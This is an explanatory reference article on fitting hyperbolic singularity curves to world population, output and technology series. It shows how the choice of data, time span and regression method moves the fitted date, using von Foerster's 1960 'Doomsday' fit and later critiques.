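# Fitting Singularity Dates to Hyperbolic Growth: How Regression Choices Move the Date and Why Agreement Between Fits Can Mislead

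## What a hyperbolic fit is and how it yields a date

Hyperbolic growth is growth that speeds up as the growing quantity gets larger, and speeds up so strongly that the curve describing it reaches infinity at a finite date. The general equation is

y = C/(t* − t)^k

Here y is the measured quantity, such as population, and t is the date. The other three letters stand for numbers to estimate from the data. The singularity date, t*, is when the curve reaches infinity. The difference t* − t is the time remaining, and the exponent, k, is the power to which the equation raises it. The scale constant, C, sets the height of the curve. When k = 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola.

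Researchers have fitted such curves to world population, economic output, lists of historical milestones and measures of progress in artificial intelligence, and each fit yields a singularity date. This date, t*, is a parameter of the equation, much as the slope is a parameter of a straight line, although its name suggests an event. Because no population can become infinite, the real series must depart from the curve before t*, and the equation contains no information about the cause.

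The best-known of these dates is Friday, 13 November 2026. It comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short article in *Science* that fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population. The fit has only three parameters and 24 data points, so it is a convenient example.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Bacteria with unlimited food double every few hours, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, in the example that the mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, uses to introduce the 1960 article. Each bacterium divides at the same pace however many others there are, so the growth of the whole colony is proportional to its size:

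dN/dt = rN

N is the population (the y of the general equation) and r is a constant growth rate. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the population at time zero. The doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r, at any population size. The colony soon becomes enormous, but its size is finite at every date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds roughly exponential growth in the earliest part of the human record, from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, when the population took about 3,000 years to triple.

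More recent centuries look different. By Hart's dates there were about 500 million people in the late fifteenth century, 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926 and 4 billion in 1974. Those doublings took more than 300 years, then 121 years, then 48. Exponential growth would have made the intervals equal. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, so the doublings crowd together as t* approaches, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite number of years. (The next doubling, to 8 billion in 2022, again took 48 years, so by then the shrinking had stopped.)

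### From a growth law to a date

Doubling times shrink when the growth rate itself rises with the size of the population. To write that down, replace the constant r with aN^(1/k), where a is a new constant:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Solving this takes four steps. First gather everything that contains N on the left:

N^(−1 − 1/k) dN = a dt

Then integrate both sides, which brings in a constant of integration:

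−kN^(−1/k) = at + constant

Divide by −k, and write B for the constant in its new form:

N^(−1/k) = B − (a/k)t

The right-hand side now falls at a steady rate, so it must reach zero at some date, and N^(−1/k) can only reach zero if N goes to infinity. That date is t* = kB/a. Putting t* in place of B gives N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(t* − t), and raising both sides to the power −k gives

N = C/(t* − t)^k, with C = (k/a)^k

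So the singularity date comes from the constant of integration. The growth law on its own contains no date. It fixes how fast a population of a given size grows, and every population that obeys it has a singularity somewhere ahead. To find out where, one has to know how large the population was in some particular year. If it was N₁ in year t₁, then

t* = t₁ + (k/a)N₁^(−1/k)

and a larger population in that year means an earlier t*. In practice an analyst has many observations, all of them with errors, and no direct knowledge of a or k. Hence the need for a fit.

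With k = 1 the growth law becomes dN/dt = aN², so the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population. In Korotayev's example from *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, a rise in population from 10 million to 100 million multiplies the yearly increase by a hundred. Under exponential growth, the same rise would multiply it by ten. His explanation, which builds on work by the economist Michael Kremer, is that a population ten times larger must have technology able to feed ten times as many people, and also has ten times as many potential inventors to improve it. Larger values of k describe a weaker feedback. At k = 2 growth is proportional to N^1.5, and as k increases further the law approaches exponential growth.

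The doubling time follows directly from the solution. N doubles when the time remaining has shrunk to 2^(−1/k) of what it was, so

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t* − t)

For k = 1, the doubling time is exactly half the time remaining before the singularity date. A population on a simple hyperbola 100 years before that date will double in 50 years, double again in the next 25, and so on.

### The reciprocal plot and the log-log plot

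Analysts use two standard pictures to judge whether a series is hyperbolic. The simpler is the reciprocal plot, which shows 1/N against the date. With k = 1, turning the equation upside down gives

1/N = (t* − t)/C

This is a falling straight line with slope −1/C that reaches zero at t*, so anyone can read the date off the graph with a ruler. Physicists routinely use this method for quantities that diverge at a phase transition. Yakovenko recommends it and says he knows of no demographic paper that had included such a graph. The line through his population data from 1700 onwards reaches zero in 2030.

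The following calculation, made for this reference, applies the method to Hart's round numbers. In units of one per billion people, 1/N was 1 in 1805, 0.5 in 1926 and 0.25 in 1974. A line through the 1805 and 1926 points falls by 0.5 in 121 years, so it falls by the remaining 0.5 in another 121 and reaches zero in 2047. A line through the 1926 and 1974 points reaches zero in 2022. If the data followed an exact simple hyperbola, these would be the same line, but here they reach zero 25 years apart.

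The reciprocal plot is useful because one can draw it without knowing t*, but it gives a straight line only when k = 1. For any other exponent, N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line instead, and plotting it requires a value of k.

The log-log plot handles any exponent. Taking logarithms of the general equation gives

log N = log C − k log(t* − t)

so a graph of log N against the logarithm of the time remaining is a straight line whose steepness is k. Fitting that line is called power-law regression. But its horizontal axis is the time *remaining*, and nobody can place a single point on it without first choosing a t*. Take an observation from 1958. If t* is 2027, the point belongs at 69 years remaining; if t* is 2050, it belongs at 92, a third further along. An observation from the year 1 moves by only about one percent. A change of t* therefore shifts the recent points a long way and leaves the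 ancient ones almost where they were, which alters the slope, so that each candidate date comes with an exponent of its own.

Von Foerster and colleagues, who used a log-log plot for their one figure, acknowledged that the points should fall on a straight line "if (and only if)" one has an appropriate value for the date. Yakovenko considers the plot suitable for finding the exponent but problematic for finding the singularity date. That seems right, because a straight line on a log-log plot is evidence that the chosen t* is tolerable, but other choices may give lines that look just as straight.

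### Least squares and R²

Since no curve passes through every point, an analyst needs a rule for picking the best one. The usual rule is least squares, in which the analyst chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared misfits between the curve and the data points. Squaring stops misfits above and below the curve from cancelling, and it makes one large misfit count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

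R² is the share of the variation in a series that the fitted curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared misfits to the sum of squared distances between the data and their average. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that fits no better than the average.

Hyperbolic fits often have a very high R². Korotayev fits world economic output from 1 to 1973 CE with k = 2 and gets an R² of 0.9986. The fit puts the singularity at 2005.56, or 23 July 2005, but world output was still finite on that date. R² measures how closely a curve follows the data it was fitted to, so a curve with a very high R² can still be useless a few decades later.

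### The 1960 fit

Von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), had a theoretical reason to expect hyperbolic growth before he looked at any data. The standard population model at the time was the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off because growth per head falls as numbers rise and members compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this model for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. They argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions, and that once the links are strong enough, the whole population amounts to a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be a more capable coalition, so growth per head should rise with numbers. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern (2026) explains that von Foerster, unlike Thomas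 Malthus, did not think famine, disease and war would hold back a species able to organise itself against them.

They wrote the idea as a growth rate of aN^(1/k), which is the law solved above, and called it tentatively a "weak function" of N. (The fit then returned a k of almost exactly 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to N. That is hardly weak.)

An obvious difficulty with the argument is that the people of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia were not in communication with one another for most of the two thousand years in question, and Korotayev thinks social scientists had good grounds to dismiss such models as the "demographic adventures of physicists". He answers that by the end of the first millennium BCE the great majority of humanity already lived within one connected system, across which inventions spread. This makes the theory less implausible, but it replaces the idea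 of a coalition against nature with the looser one of techniques spreading slowly.

Von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of others and left 1958 out of the calculations. They chose the whole world over single regions because local fluctuations and migration matter less at that scale.

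They then estimated all three parameters together by least squares:

| Parameter | 1960 estimate |
|---|---|
| Singularity date, t* | 2026.87 ± 5.50 |
| Scale constant, C | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 |
| Exponent, k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The typical error (root mean square deviation) was about 7 percent. C is the population the equation gives for one year before the singularity date, here 179 billion. For November 1960, 66 years before that date, the equation gives about 2.8 billion people, and for the year 1 about 95 million (calculations made for this reference). The actual population in 1960 was roughly 3 billion, so the formula was within its usual margin of error when it was published. It tracked world population fairly well until around 1993.

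The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own general formula with k = 0.990 gives 0.503. The error does not affect t*, but Shendruk (2026) may have repeated it in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, which puts the doubling time in 1960 at about 30 years, as 0.445 implies. The corrected figure is 33 years. The difference is small for later dates. Shendruk gives doubling times of five years for 2016 and half a year for the end of 2025, while the corrected fraction gives about five years and a little over five months.

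A hyperbola can fit two thousand years of population data well and still fail outside that range, in either direction. Von Foerster and colleagues defended their extrapolation by pointing out that it reached only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is fair in calendar years, but over that interval the fitted population rises from 3 billion to infinity, because a hyperbola climbs fastest near t*. They also ran the curve backwards, partly for fun. It gives a conceivable 200,000 people a million years ago, but a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They took this as a sign that their assumption that people communicate fails in the deep past.

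The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the science does not support such precision. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so two decimals cannot identify a single day. The stated error of ±5.50 years runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, about four thousand days. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless gave that Friday as the most likely date.

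It is harder to tell how serious the rest of it was. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern, who has read his papers, finds that he never broke character in public. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with him and says it was a tongue-in-cheek attempt to show how hopeless a stationary model was and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources did. On this reading, the singularity date was an argument for slowing growth so that the population would stop following the curve. The article ends with a call to halve the birth rate, which Hart observes people have since done.

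### The choices behind a fitted date

Von Foerster and colleagues got from their data to a date in about half a page. Anyone who repeats the exercise on another series has to make the same decisions, and a few that they could skip:

1. Which series to fit, and over which years. They took world population and started at the time of Christ.
2. Whether to fix the exponent in advance or estimate it along with the date.
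3. Which errors to minimise, and which rival curves to try on the same data. They did not state whether they squared misfits in people or in percentages, and although they discussed the logistic curve they reported no fit of it.
4. How to put an error bar on the date.
5. Which later observations would count against the fit.
6. With a milestone list, which events belong on it and how to turn the gaps between them into a rate.
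7. How much to conclude when a fit to some quite different series lands on nearly the same date.

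## Choosing the series and the span of years

Even with the same equation and method, different data can give very different singularity dates. The smallest possible fit, a reciprocal line through two observations with k = 1, is enough to show this.

### Five dates from one table

The Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, includes a table of world population in a teaching module on growth models. It has 906 million people in 1800 and 1,608 million in 1900. In units of one per billion people, the reciprocals are 1.104 and 0.622, so the line falls by 0.482 in a century. At that pace it needs another 129 years to fall the remaining 0.622, and it reaches zero in 2029. Other pairs from the same table give other dates (all calculated for this reference):

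| Pair of years | Population (millions) | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 and 1900 | 906 and 1,608 | 2029 |
| 1900 and 1950 | 1,608 and 2,517 | 2038 |
| 1910 and 1920 | 1,750 and 1,834 | 2128 |
| 1950 and 1960 | 2,517 and 3,005 | 2012 |
| 1970 and 1985 | 3,707 and 4,850 | 2034 |

The dates move because each one is equivalent to a growth rate. On a simple hyperbola, the yearly growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left until the singularity. In the 1950s the population grew by about 1.8 percent a year, and one divided by 0.018 is about 56 years. Counted from 1955, that gives a date of about 2011, within a year of the one in the table. Between 1910 and 1920, a decade with a world war and an influenza pandemic, growth was only about 0.5 percent a year, which implies about 200 years and a date in the 22nd century.

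Small errors in the data also move the date. If the earlier population in a pair is 1 percent too low, the date comes out about three years too early, both for 1800–1900 and for 1950–1960. Real errors are larger. *Historical Estimates of World Population*, a compilation of figures from eight sources, has estimates for 1950 between 2,400 and 2,556 million. With those two figures, the 1950–1960 pair gives dates of 2000 and 2017. For 1800 the estimates run from 813 to 1,125 million, and the 1800–1900 pair gives dates from 2002 to 2133.

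A regression on many points is less sensitive to any one of them, but its result still depends on the span of years chosen because it averages over the growth rates in that span.

### One function, two dates

Yakovenko in effect ran this experiment on the whole record. He took population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards and fitted a curve slightly more general than the hyperbola:

N = M/(e^((t* − t)/T) − 1)

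M is a population scale and T is a length of time. When the time remaining is much longer than T, the exponential term is so large that subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, and the population grows exponentially. When the time remaining is much shorter than T, e^x − 1 is nearly equal to x, and the curve becomes a simple hyperbola with C = MT. The function can therefore describe both slow ancient growth and a later approach to a singularity. If one unchanging law governed all of history, one set of constants should fit all of it.

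He needed two:

| | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 1700 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity date, t* | 3130 | 2030 |
| Time scale, T | 2,800 years | 593 years |
| Population scale, M | 0.39 billion | 0.443 billion |
| Scale constant, C = MT | 10.9 × 10^11 | 2.63 × 10^11 |

The same function gives singularity dates eleven centuries apart. The two curves cross in 1693, at about 580 million people, where the population grows by about 0.09 percent a year on the first curve and 0.39 percent on the second (calculations made for this reference). If the older pattern had continued, there would be about 800 million people today, a tenth of the actual number. The crossing date is weak evidence of when the pattern changed, because the data were split at 1700, and two curves that both pass close to the estimate for 1700 have to cross near that year.

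Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. Before 1700, it drifted between roughly 250 and 285 parts per million with no relation to population. This is fair evidence that fuel use and population grew together, but any two quantities that accelerate over the same three centuries will correlate fairly closely.

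Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also says that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. If he is right, population growth sped up a century or more before fossil fuels could have contributed much. He mentions the transfer of potatoes and maize from the Americas to the Old World as another possible cause of the earlier surge.

Whatever the cause, the result is bad news for the claim that one law covers all history. One could reply that the function is the same on both sides of 1700, and so in a sense the law is too. But the date comes from the constants, and they changed. Anyone who takes 2030 from the second fit as a forecast assumes that they will not change again. (Yakovenko does not assume this, and expects the population to peak around then.)

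A popular version of the claim appears in Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on economic growth. According to the essay, progress over all of human history formed "a near-perfect straight line pointed at the early 21st century". The projected date supposedly never moved by more than a century or two, so a Roman economist with modern methods would have arrived at about the same date as a modern one. On Yakovenko's fit, an analyst in 1700 would have arrived at 3130. The essay is about output and his fit is about population, but estimates of ancient output depend heavily on estimates of ancient population, so the comparison seems fair.

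The earlier fit deserves some caution for two reasons. The pair of curves has six adjustable constants and a single curve has three, so the pair was bound to follow the data more closely. Also, no population counts exist for most of the 11,700 years before 1700.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and were not widespread until the nineteenth. For earlier dates, many of the series in this field draw on one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Kremer (1993), the best-known economic paper on the subject, argued that population growth has been proportional to population since prehistoric times, and took much of its data from the atlas. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What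 We Owe the Future*, traces the atlas's use in other sources. The economist Angus Maddison, whose output figures Korotayev fits, filled gaps with the atlas and relied heavily on it for everything before 1500. HYDE, the database behind Yakovenko's figures for the years before 1800, also uses it.

How McEvedy and Jones got their numbers is therefore important. The economic historian Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, went through the atlas and identified four overlapping methods:

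- They started from the first official census and worked backwards. This can succeed where parish registers or similar records give births and deaths, as in England back to 1541, but few places have such records.
- They assumed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They defended their low figure for the year 1 partly on the ground that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.
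- They gave countries without evidence the growth rates of countries they considered similar. Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.
- They guessed how many people a given kind of economy could support.

Some of the resulting figures are suspiciously regular. Austria gains 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800, and about a third of all countries have the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones printed estimates for Germany before the late Middle Ages and for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but acknowledged that they had almost no data for the first and nothing on which to base a calculation for the second.

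Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who use the country figures in regressions. A world total could be more accurate than the country figures behind it, because independent errors partly cancel. But if the same growth rate is used for dozens of countries, an error in that rate carries into the total without canceling. The atlas's world totals are close to earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because McEvedy and Jones aimed for consistency with their predecessors.

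Back-projected and interpolated figures are a problem for curve fitting because they are smooth by construction. Suppose an analyst has real evidence for 1000 and 1500 and uses a formula to fill in 1100, 1200, 1300 and 1400. The four new points lie on a curve, so any smooth function that passes through the endpoints will come close to them, and R² rises. A standard regression also treats them as four more independent observations and reports a smaller error, even though they add no new evidence about the period.

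This smoothing does not automatically favour a hyperbola. McEvedy and Jones (1978) assumed exponential growth in the distant past, and Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth in the earliest part of his series. His finding may reflect how early farming populations actually grew, or it may only reproduce McEvedy and Jones's assumption.

The range of estimates across sources gives some idea of how uncertain early population figures are. For the year 1, the figures in *Historical Estimates of World Population* run from 170 million (the atlas's estimate) to 400 million. The 1960 curve gives about 95 million, which is below all of them. For the year 1000, the figures in *Historical Estimates* run from 254 to 345 million, and the MAA table has a lower figure of 200 million.

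Two-point fits with k = 1 show how this affects the date (calculations made for this reference). With the MAA figures, the years 1000 and 1650 give 2027, which appears to confirm von Foerster's date. The atlas has the same 545 million for 1650 but 265 million for 1000, which moves the date to 2265. With the full range of estimates for both years, the date ranges from 2217 to 3444.

Fits to the first millennium give worse results. The atlas's figures for the years 1 and 1000 give a singularity in 2788. A United Nations series from the 1990s, in which the population rises from 300 to 310 million, gives one around the year 31,000. In the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben's series, the population falls slightly over the same period, from 255 to 254 million, so the fit gives no future singularity.

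### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel examined these data because people who expect artificial intelligence to cause explosive growth often cite the long hyperbolic trend. He concluded that there is very little support for the trend before the industrial era. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He instead favors a one-off transition, in which growth rates rose greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution without continuing any older pattern.

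Garfinkel ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 to estimate the power 1/k in the growth law, which is 1 for a simple hyperbola and 0 for exponential growth. The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Taken at face value, this rules out a simple hyperbola (k = 1) but not exponential growth. Garfinkel put little weight on the estimate, because a regression on unreliable data is unreliable whatever its result.

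In his reply, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. An error of 50 percent in the estimate for the year 1 is enough to remove most of the acceleration. He compared two cases. If the population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have multiplied by about 13,000 in the earlier period. Nobody believes that, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, constant growth implies a factor of about 100 for the earlier period, which is far easier to believe. The atlas gives a factor of about 40, from 4 million to 170 million.

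Christiano disagreed about what follows. Without the bad data, he argued, one falls back on whichever model was more plausible beforehand. He thinks continuous acceleration with random noise is more plausible, because the main rival, a series of separate exponential eras, has more parameters and fits the years after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that the data after 1500 are also poor. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. Garfinkel also gives more weight than Christiano does to economic historians' accounts, in which farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons.

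David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run output, objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether the growth rate was proportional to size (k = 1), when any positive value of 1/k produces a singularity at a finite date. Roodman's estimate of 1/k for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, or k ≈ 1.8. Garfinkel accepted the objection. A singularity at a finite date therefore remains possible, but there is hardly support for any particular date, since the interval of −0.2 to 0.5 for 1/k extends from no singularity to a curve with k = 2.

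Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating trend in his own writing about AI, reviewed the dispute in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* and still considered the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The evidence supports about that much. Growth was certainly faster in the last few centuries than in the ten thousand years before them, but the surviving figures cannot show whether it rose along a hyperbola in between. If a fit includes those figures, its apparent support from two thousand years of data therefore comes largely from modelling assumptions.

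### Population, output or technology

Population is only one candidate for y. A larger economy can support more people or make each person richer, and Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that the balance between the two has shifted. For most of history, growth mostly increased the population, while living standards barely changed. In the last century or so, families have become smaller and living standards have risen. Someone who believes that growth comes from the total capacity to innovate therefore has a reason to prefer total output, which continued to accelerate for a time after population growth began to slow.

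Korotayev's world-output fit has a theoretical basis in a model he developed with Malkov and Khaltourina. Total output is mN + SN, where m is the minimum a person needs to survive and S is the surplus each person produces beyond it. In the model, S rises in proportion to population, so the total surplus SN rises with the *square* of population. If population follows a hyperbola with k = 1, the surplus follows one with k = 2. In billions of 1990 international dollars, his fitted equation is

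output = 17,355,487/(2005.56 − t)²

The equation gives an output of $16.4 trillion for 1973 and $4.3 billion for the year 1. For a population of 170 million, the lowest estimate, the year 1 figure is about $25 per person per year, which is too little to live on (calculations made for this reference). It is this low partly because the equation describes only the surplus and leaves out the subsistence term mN, which made up most of ancient output. Even an error of $100 billion in the year 1 would be less than 1 percent of 1973 output, so it hardly affects R². The singularity date comes almost entirely from the last century or two of the two thousand years the fit covers.

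Korotayev describes output growth and population growth as sides of the same coin. In his model, both should reach infinity at the same time, but the published dates are about 21 years apart. The two fits use different sources and end in different years, which may be enough to explain the gap. If so, the choice of data alone makes such dates uncertain by decades.

Output per person is the ratio of two such series. If output has k = 2 and population has k = 1, with the same t*, the ratio has k = 1. In practice, output per person is nearly flat until the industrial era, so a long span adds little information about its acceleration. Total output also comes in several versions. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the version of economist Bradford De Long's series that excludes the value of new kinds of goods. Including that value would raise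 recent growth and presumably make the fitted date earlier.

The logarithm of output is a worse choice, although it is common on graphs. If output follows a hyperbola, its logarithm also goes to infinity at t*, but much more slowly and not along a hyperbola. A reciprocal line with k = 1 through the values of Korotayev's curve for 1900 and 1950, about $1,557 billion and $5,622 billion, gives a date of 1969. Using the natural logarithm of each value instead gives 2236 if the unit is a billion dollars and 3044 if it is a single dollar (calculations made for this reference). A singularity date should not depend on the unit, and a date fitted to output itself does not, because changing the unit only multiplies output by a constant. The same change adds a constant to the logarithm, which alters its proportional growth rate and therefore the date.

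The technology series of Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, measures something else again. They divide the last 40,000 years into four eras of production, from hunting and gathering to what they call the scientific-cybernetic era, with six phases in each. The rate of technological change is one divided by the length of a phase. A phase of 10,000 years counts as 0.0001 transitions a year, and one of 40 years as 0.025. (This makes the series a milestone list.)

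People usually quote the date from this work as 2106, about a century after the output date. The data that Grinin and colleagues had actually observed give a different one:

| | Observed phases only | With four forecast phases added |
|---|---|---|
| Last phase in the fit begins | 1955 | 2070 |
| Singularity date, t* | 2018 | 2106 |
| Exponent, k | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| R² | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The extra phases begin in 1995, 2030, 2055 and 2070 and last 35, 25, 15 and 10 years. Their lengths come from a theory that the phases of each era keep roughly the same proportions. Grinin and colleagues say this openly and treat the second fit as their main result because they argue that technology moves in long cycles and that a new acceleration is due after the 2030s. The data already showed some slowdown, since the last observed phase lasted 40 years and the one before it lasted 26. Still, these four added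 points move the date by 88 years, and the later date is only as reliable as the theory that supplied them. R² is the same to two decimals in both fits, so it does not show how much the date depends on the added points. *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020), the journal version of the work, gives 2106 in its highlights but puts the singularity in the early twenty-first century in its abstract.

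### Long spans, short spans and known breaks

A long span makes it possible to tell one exponent from another because the time remaining until the singularity varies much more, from decades to millennia. A short span can also reflect a passing episode, as the pair 1910–1920 does. Anyone who claims that the same process has operated since antiquity has to include data from that period.

Much of that advantage disappears when the early figures are guesses. A long span also contains less growth than its length in years suggests. By the atlas's figures, world population doubled almost twice between the years 1 and 1700, and three times between 1700 and 1985.

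Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about how much weight to give each period. If accelerations tend to come after a certain amount of growth, each doubling is a unit of evidence and the recent centuries matter most, whereas every century counts equally if accelerations come at random moments in time. The first view seems more natural when fitting a hyperbola, because the equation ties the pace of change to the size already reached. It also means that the ancient data points provide less evidence than you might expect from their number.

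A short span such as 1700–2000 has better data and may lie within a single regime, but it can support only a claim about those three centuries. Yakovenko's series changes source at 1800, from HYDE to a different compilation, and an analyst using a short span has to check whether such a change of source could be mistaken for a change in growth.

The last year included in a fit also affects the singularity date. *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014), a review article, finds that population grew faster than exponentially until the mid-1960s and more slowly than exponentially for some decades afterwards. The MAA table shows this change in five-year steps. The pair 1965–1970 gives a singularity in 2016, 1970–1975 gives 2024, 1975–1980 gives 2036 and 1980–1985 gives 2041 (calculations made for this reference). The singularity date moves 25 years later as the data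 advance by 15 years, whereas under steady exponential growth it would move exactly 15 years later.

A fit that runs through such a break mixes two kinds of growth, so its t* describes neither. Ending the fit in the 1960s is therefore right for anyone who wants to know how the population grew up to then. According to the same review, carbon dioxide kept accelerating until 1990, so each series needs its own stopping point.

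Ending the data before the break makes a fit less useful for forecasting. It removes the observations that do not fit the curve, so a high R² on the rest is to be expected, and the resulting date extrapolates a trend that the series has already left. Von Foerster and colleagues could not have included the break in 1960 because it had not happened yet. An analyst today should give a reason for the cutoff that does not depend on how well the curve fits, and should also report the dates that other reasonable cutoffs produce.

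## How the exponent and the date compensate for each other

After choosing a data series and a time span, an analyst still has to estimate three numbers. Two of them, the exponent and the singularity date (when the curve reaches infinity), both affect how steeply the fitted curve climbs toward the end of the data. A larger exponent makes it steeper and a later date makes it less steep, so the two can partly offset each other. If both increase together, the singularity date can move by decades while the curve hardly changes over the years that have data.

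### The trade-off

The equation in logarithms is log N = log C − k log(t* − t). With natural logarithms, the slope of log N against time is the yearly growth rate, g, so differentiating gives

g = k/(t* − t)

Solving for the date gives

t* = t + k/g

Suppose the curve has to match the growth rate in the last year of the data. That settles t and g, and any change in the exponent then moves the date by

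Δt* = Δk/g

On the 1960 curve, the growth rate in 1958 was 1.4 percent, so 1/g is about 70 years and a change of 0.13 in k moves the date by about nine years. For curves with that same growth rate in 1958, k = 0.7 gives a date of 2008, k = 1 gives 2029 and k = 1.9 gives 2094 (calculations made for this reference).

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, recommend a plot that makes the trade-off visible. They plot 1/g, the inverse of the growth rate, against the date. On a hyperbolic curve

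1/g = (t* − t)/k

so the points fall on a straight line with slope −1/k that reaches zero at t*. This works for any exponent and needs no trial date. Now imagine several lines through the last point, each with a different slope. The steepest has the smallest k and reaches zero first.

The drawback is that growth rates are much noisier than populations. From the MAA table, 1/g is 213 years for the 1910s and 56 years for the 1950s. A line through those two points reaches zero in 1969, with k = 0.26 (calculation made for this reference). Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues smooth their population figures before computing growth rates, and get a singularity in 2026 from the first 290 years of the industrial era. They warn that data far from a singularity inevitably give large errors in the fitted parameters, even when the curve appears to fit well. Physicists have met the same problem with liquids near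 a critical point and with materials that form glasses.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the curve matches the growth rate at the end of the data. An ordinary power-law regression does not match that rate, because it gives a population in the year 600 as much influence as one in 1960.

In *A world population growth model*, the political scientist Taagepera (2014) averaged published estimates of world population from the year 400 onwards. The table below shows power-law regressions calculated for this reference from his averages for 400 to 1970, with the singularity date fixed at six values. The typical misfit is the root mean square misfit in log N, which is roughly the percentage error in N.

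| Date fixed at | Exponent, k | Typical misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.74 | 6.3% |
| 2010 | 0.79 | 6.4% |
| 2020 | 0.83 | 7.2% |
| 2030 | 0.87 | 8.3% |
| 2040 | 0.90 | 9.3% |
| 2050 | 0.94 | 10.3% |

The exponent rises by only about 0.004 for each year of delay, so a change of 0.13 corresponds to about 35 years instead of nine. All six curves have nearly the same growth rate, 0.37 percent, in about 1798. The rule therefore still holds, but with the growth rate of the 1790s instead of the final one. The year in which the growth rates nearly match depends on the span and on the weight each point gets, so converting an uncertainty in k into years requires knowing how the fit was done.

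A fit by eye can depart even further from the rule. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, reports a "reasonably nice fit" with a date of 2100 and k = 1.17. Under the rule, that increase in k should move the date only about 13 years later, but the date is 73 years later. It can be this late because the curve grows at just 0.8 percent in 1958, well below the actual rate.

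### Johansen and Sornette's free and fixed dates

The trade-off appears in two versions of *The End of the Growth Era?* (Johansen and Sornette, 2013), which fits world population from the year 0 to October 1999. In the final version, the best free fit has a singularity in 2078 and an exponent of about 1.9. In an early draft, the same 19 data points gave 2095 and 2.13. The typical misfit is 0.111 billion people in both. The draft's exponent is 0.23 higher and its date is 17 years later, close to the 16 years that the rule gives at 1.4 percent growth. The fits used squared misfits in numbers of people, so the large recent populations counted most and the pivot was recent.

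The two results can differ this much because many combinations of parameters fit the data almost equally well. In a plot with misfit as height and k and t* as the horizontal axes, the good fits lie along a narrow valley with a nearly flat floor. A slight change in starting point or rounding can make a computer search for the lowest point stop at a different place on that floor.

Adding more parameters did not remove the trade-off between exponent and date. Johansen and Sornette also tried a curve with an oscillation that speeds up as t* approaches, and fitted it to eight versions of the population series with different points left out or added. The dates ran from 2034 to 2062 and the exponents from 1.20 to 1.46. Sorting the eight fits by date also sorts them by exponent. They fitted a more elaborate version to US stock prices since 1790 and describe its landscape of misfits as "degenerate",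 meaning that it has many separate low points. The three best fits gave dates of 2053, 2046 and 2067, with misfits that differ by less than 0.3 percent.

One remedy is to fix the date, as they did for several series. With t* fixed, the regression has one best slope. But because the analyst chooses the date, the fit can no longer be used to estimate the date's uncertainty. The exponent will have a small error, which measures its uncertainty only if the date is right.

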